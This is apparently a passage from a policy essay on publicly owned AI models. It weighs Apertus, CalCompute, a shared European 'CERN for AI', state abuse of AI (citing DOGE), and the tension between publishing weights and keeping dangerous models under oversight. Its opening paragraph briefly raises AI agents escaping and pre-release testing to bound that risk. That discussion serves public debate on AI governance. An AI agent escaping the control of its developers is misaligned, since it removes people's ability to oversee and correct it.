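A citizens' assembly could help with that choice. Its members are residents chosen by lot, so it can include people whom no union represents. They hear from experts and then make recommendations. An assembly might recommend how small the chance of an escape had to be before a lab could release an agent, and testers would then work out how many trials were needed to show that an agent met that limit. The assembly would have an effect only if the legislature or regulator promised beforehand to adopt its recommendation or explain publicly why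 not.

### Falling behind, and state power

The usual objection to public ownership is that public models will lag behind the best ones, as Apertus does. One reply is that many public tasks don't need the best model. A government could also run somebody else's open-weight model on its own computers, which would cost much less than training one and still protect it from a sudden loss of access. But an American security agency would be reluctant to rely on a Chinese model such as Kimi K3.

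Countries could also pool their money. Supporters of a shared European laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI", after the physics center near Geneva. If a frontier model costs $1 billion to train, ten countries could split the cost at $100 million each, though they would have to pay again for its successor. They would also have to agree on who could use a model that was good at hacking, which is harder than agreeing on who can use a particle accelerator.

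The other objection is that a state with powerful AI may abuse it. Sitaraman and Pascal admit that the American government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, so they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight. They are less careful in claiming that public AI would be free from "the whims of powerful private citizens". Lockwood calls that absurd, and events have supported his view more than theirs. Musk, their example of a private citizen with too much power, became the driving force behind DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group. AI Now reports that DOGE officials proposed using AI to decide whose government jobs were essential, and that the group gained access to valuable public data. The government already owned that data, so public ownership would not have kept Musk away from it.

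Several public owners would be safer than one, for much the same reason that several labs are safer than a single national project. Swiss universities run Apertus, and a state would run CalCompute, so a president could not easily take over either. The Swiss also publish everything, which prevents any official from keeping the model from the public or secretly changing everyone's copy.

The protection that comes from publishing a model's weights becomes dangerous as models improve. If a public laboratory built a model that could break into power grids, publishing the weights would give criminals that ability, while keeping the model in a classified facility would leave a few officials in control of it. Sitaraman and Pascal set aside the debate over open and closed models, but a government that owned a frontier model could not avoid it. The government could reduce the danger by letting Congress,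 the courts and outside testers inspect the model and the records of its use, but they would all depend on the agency to show them everything.
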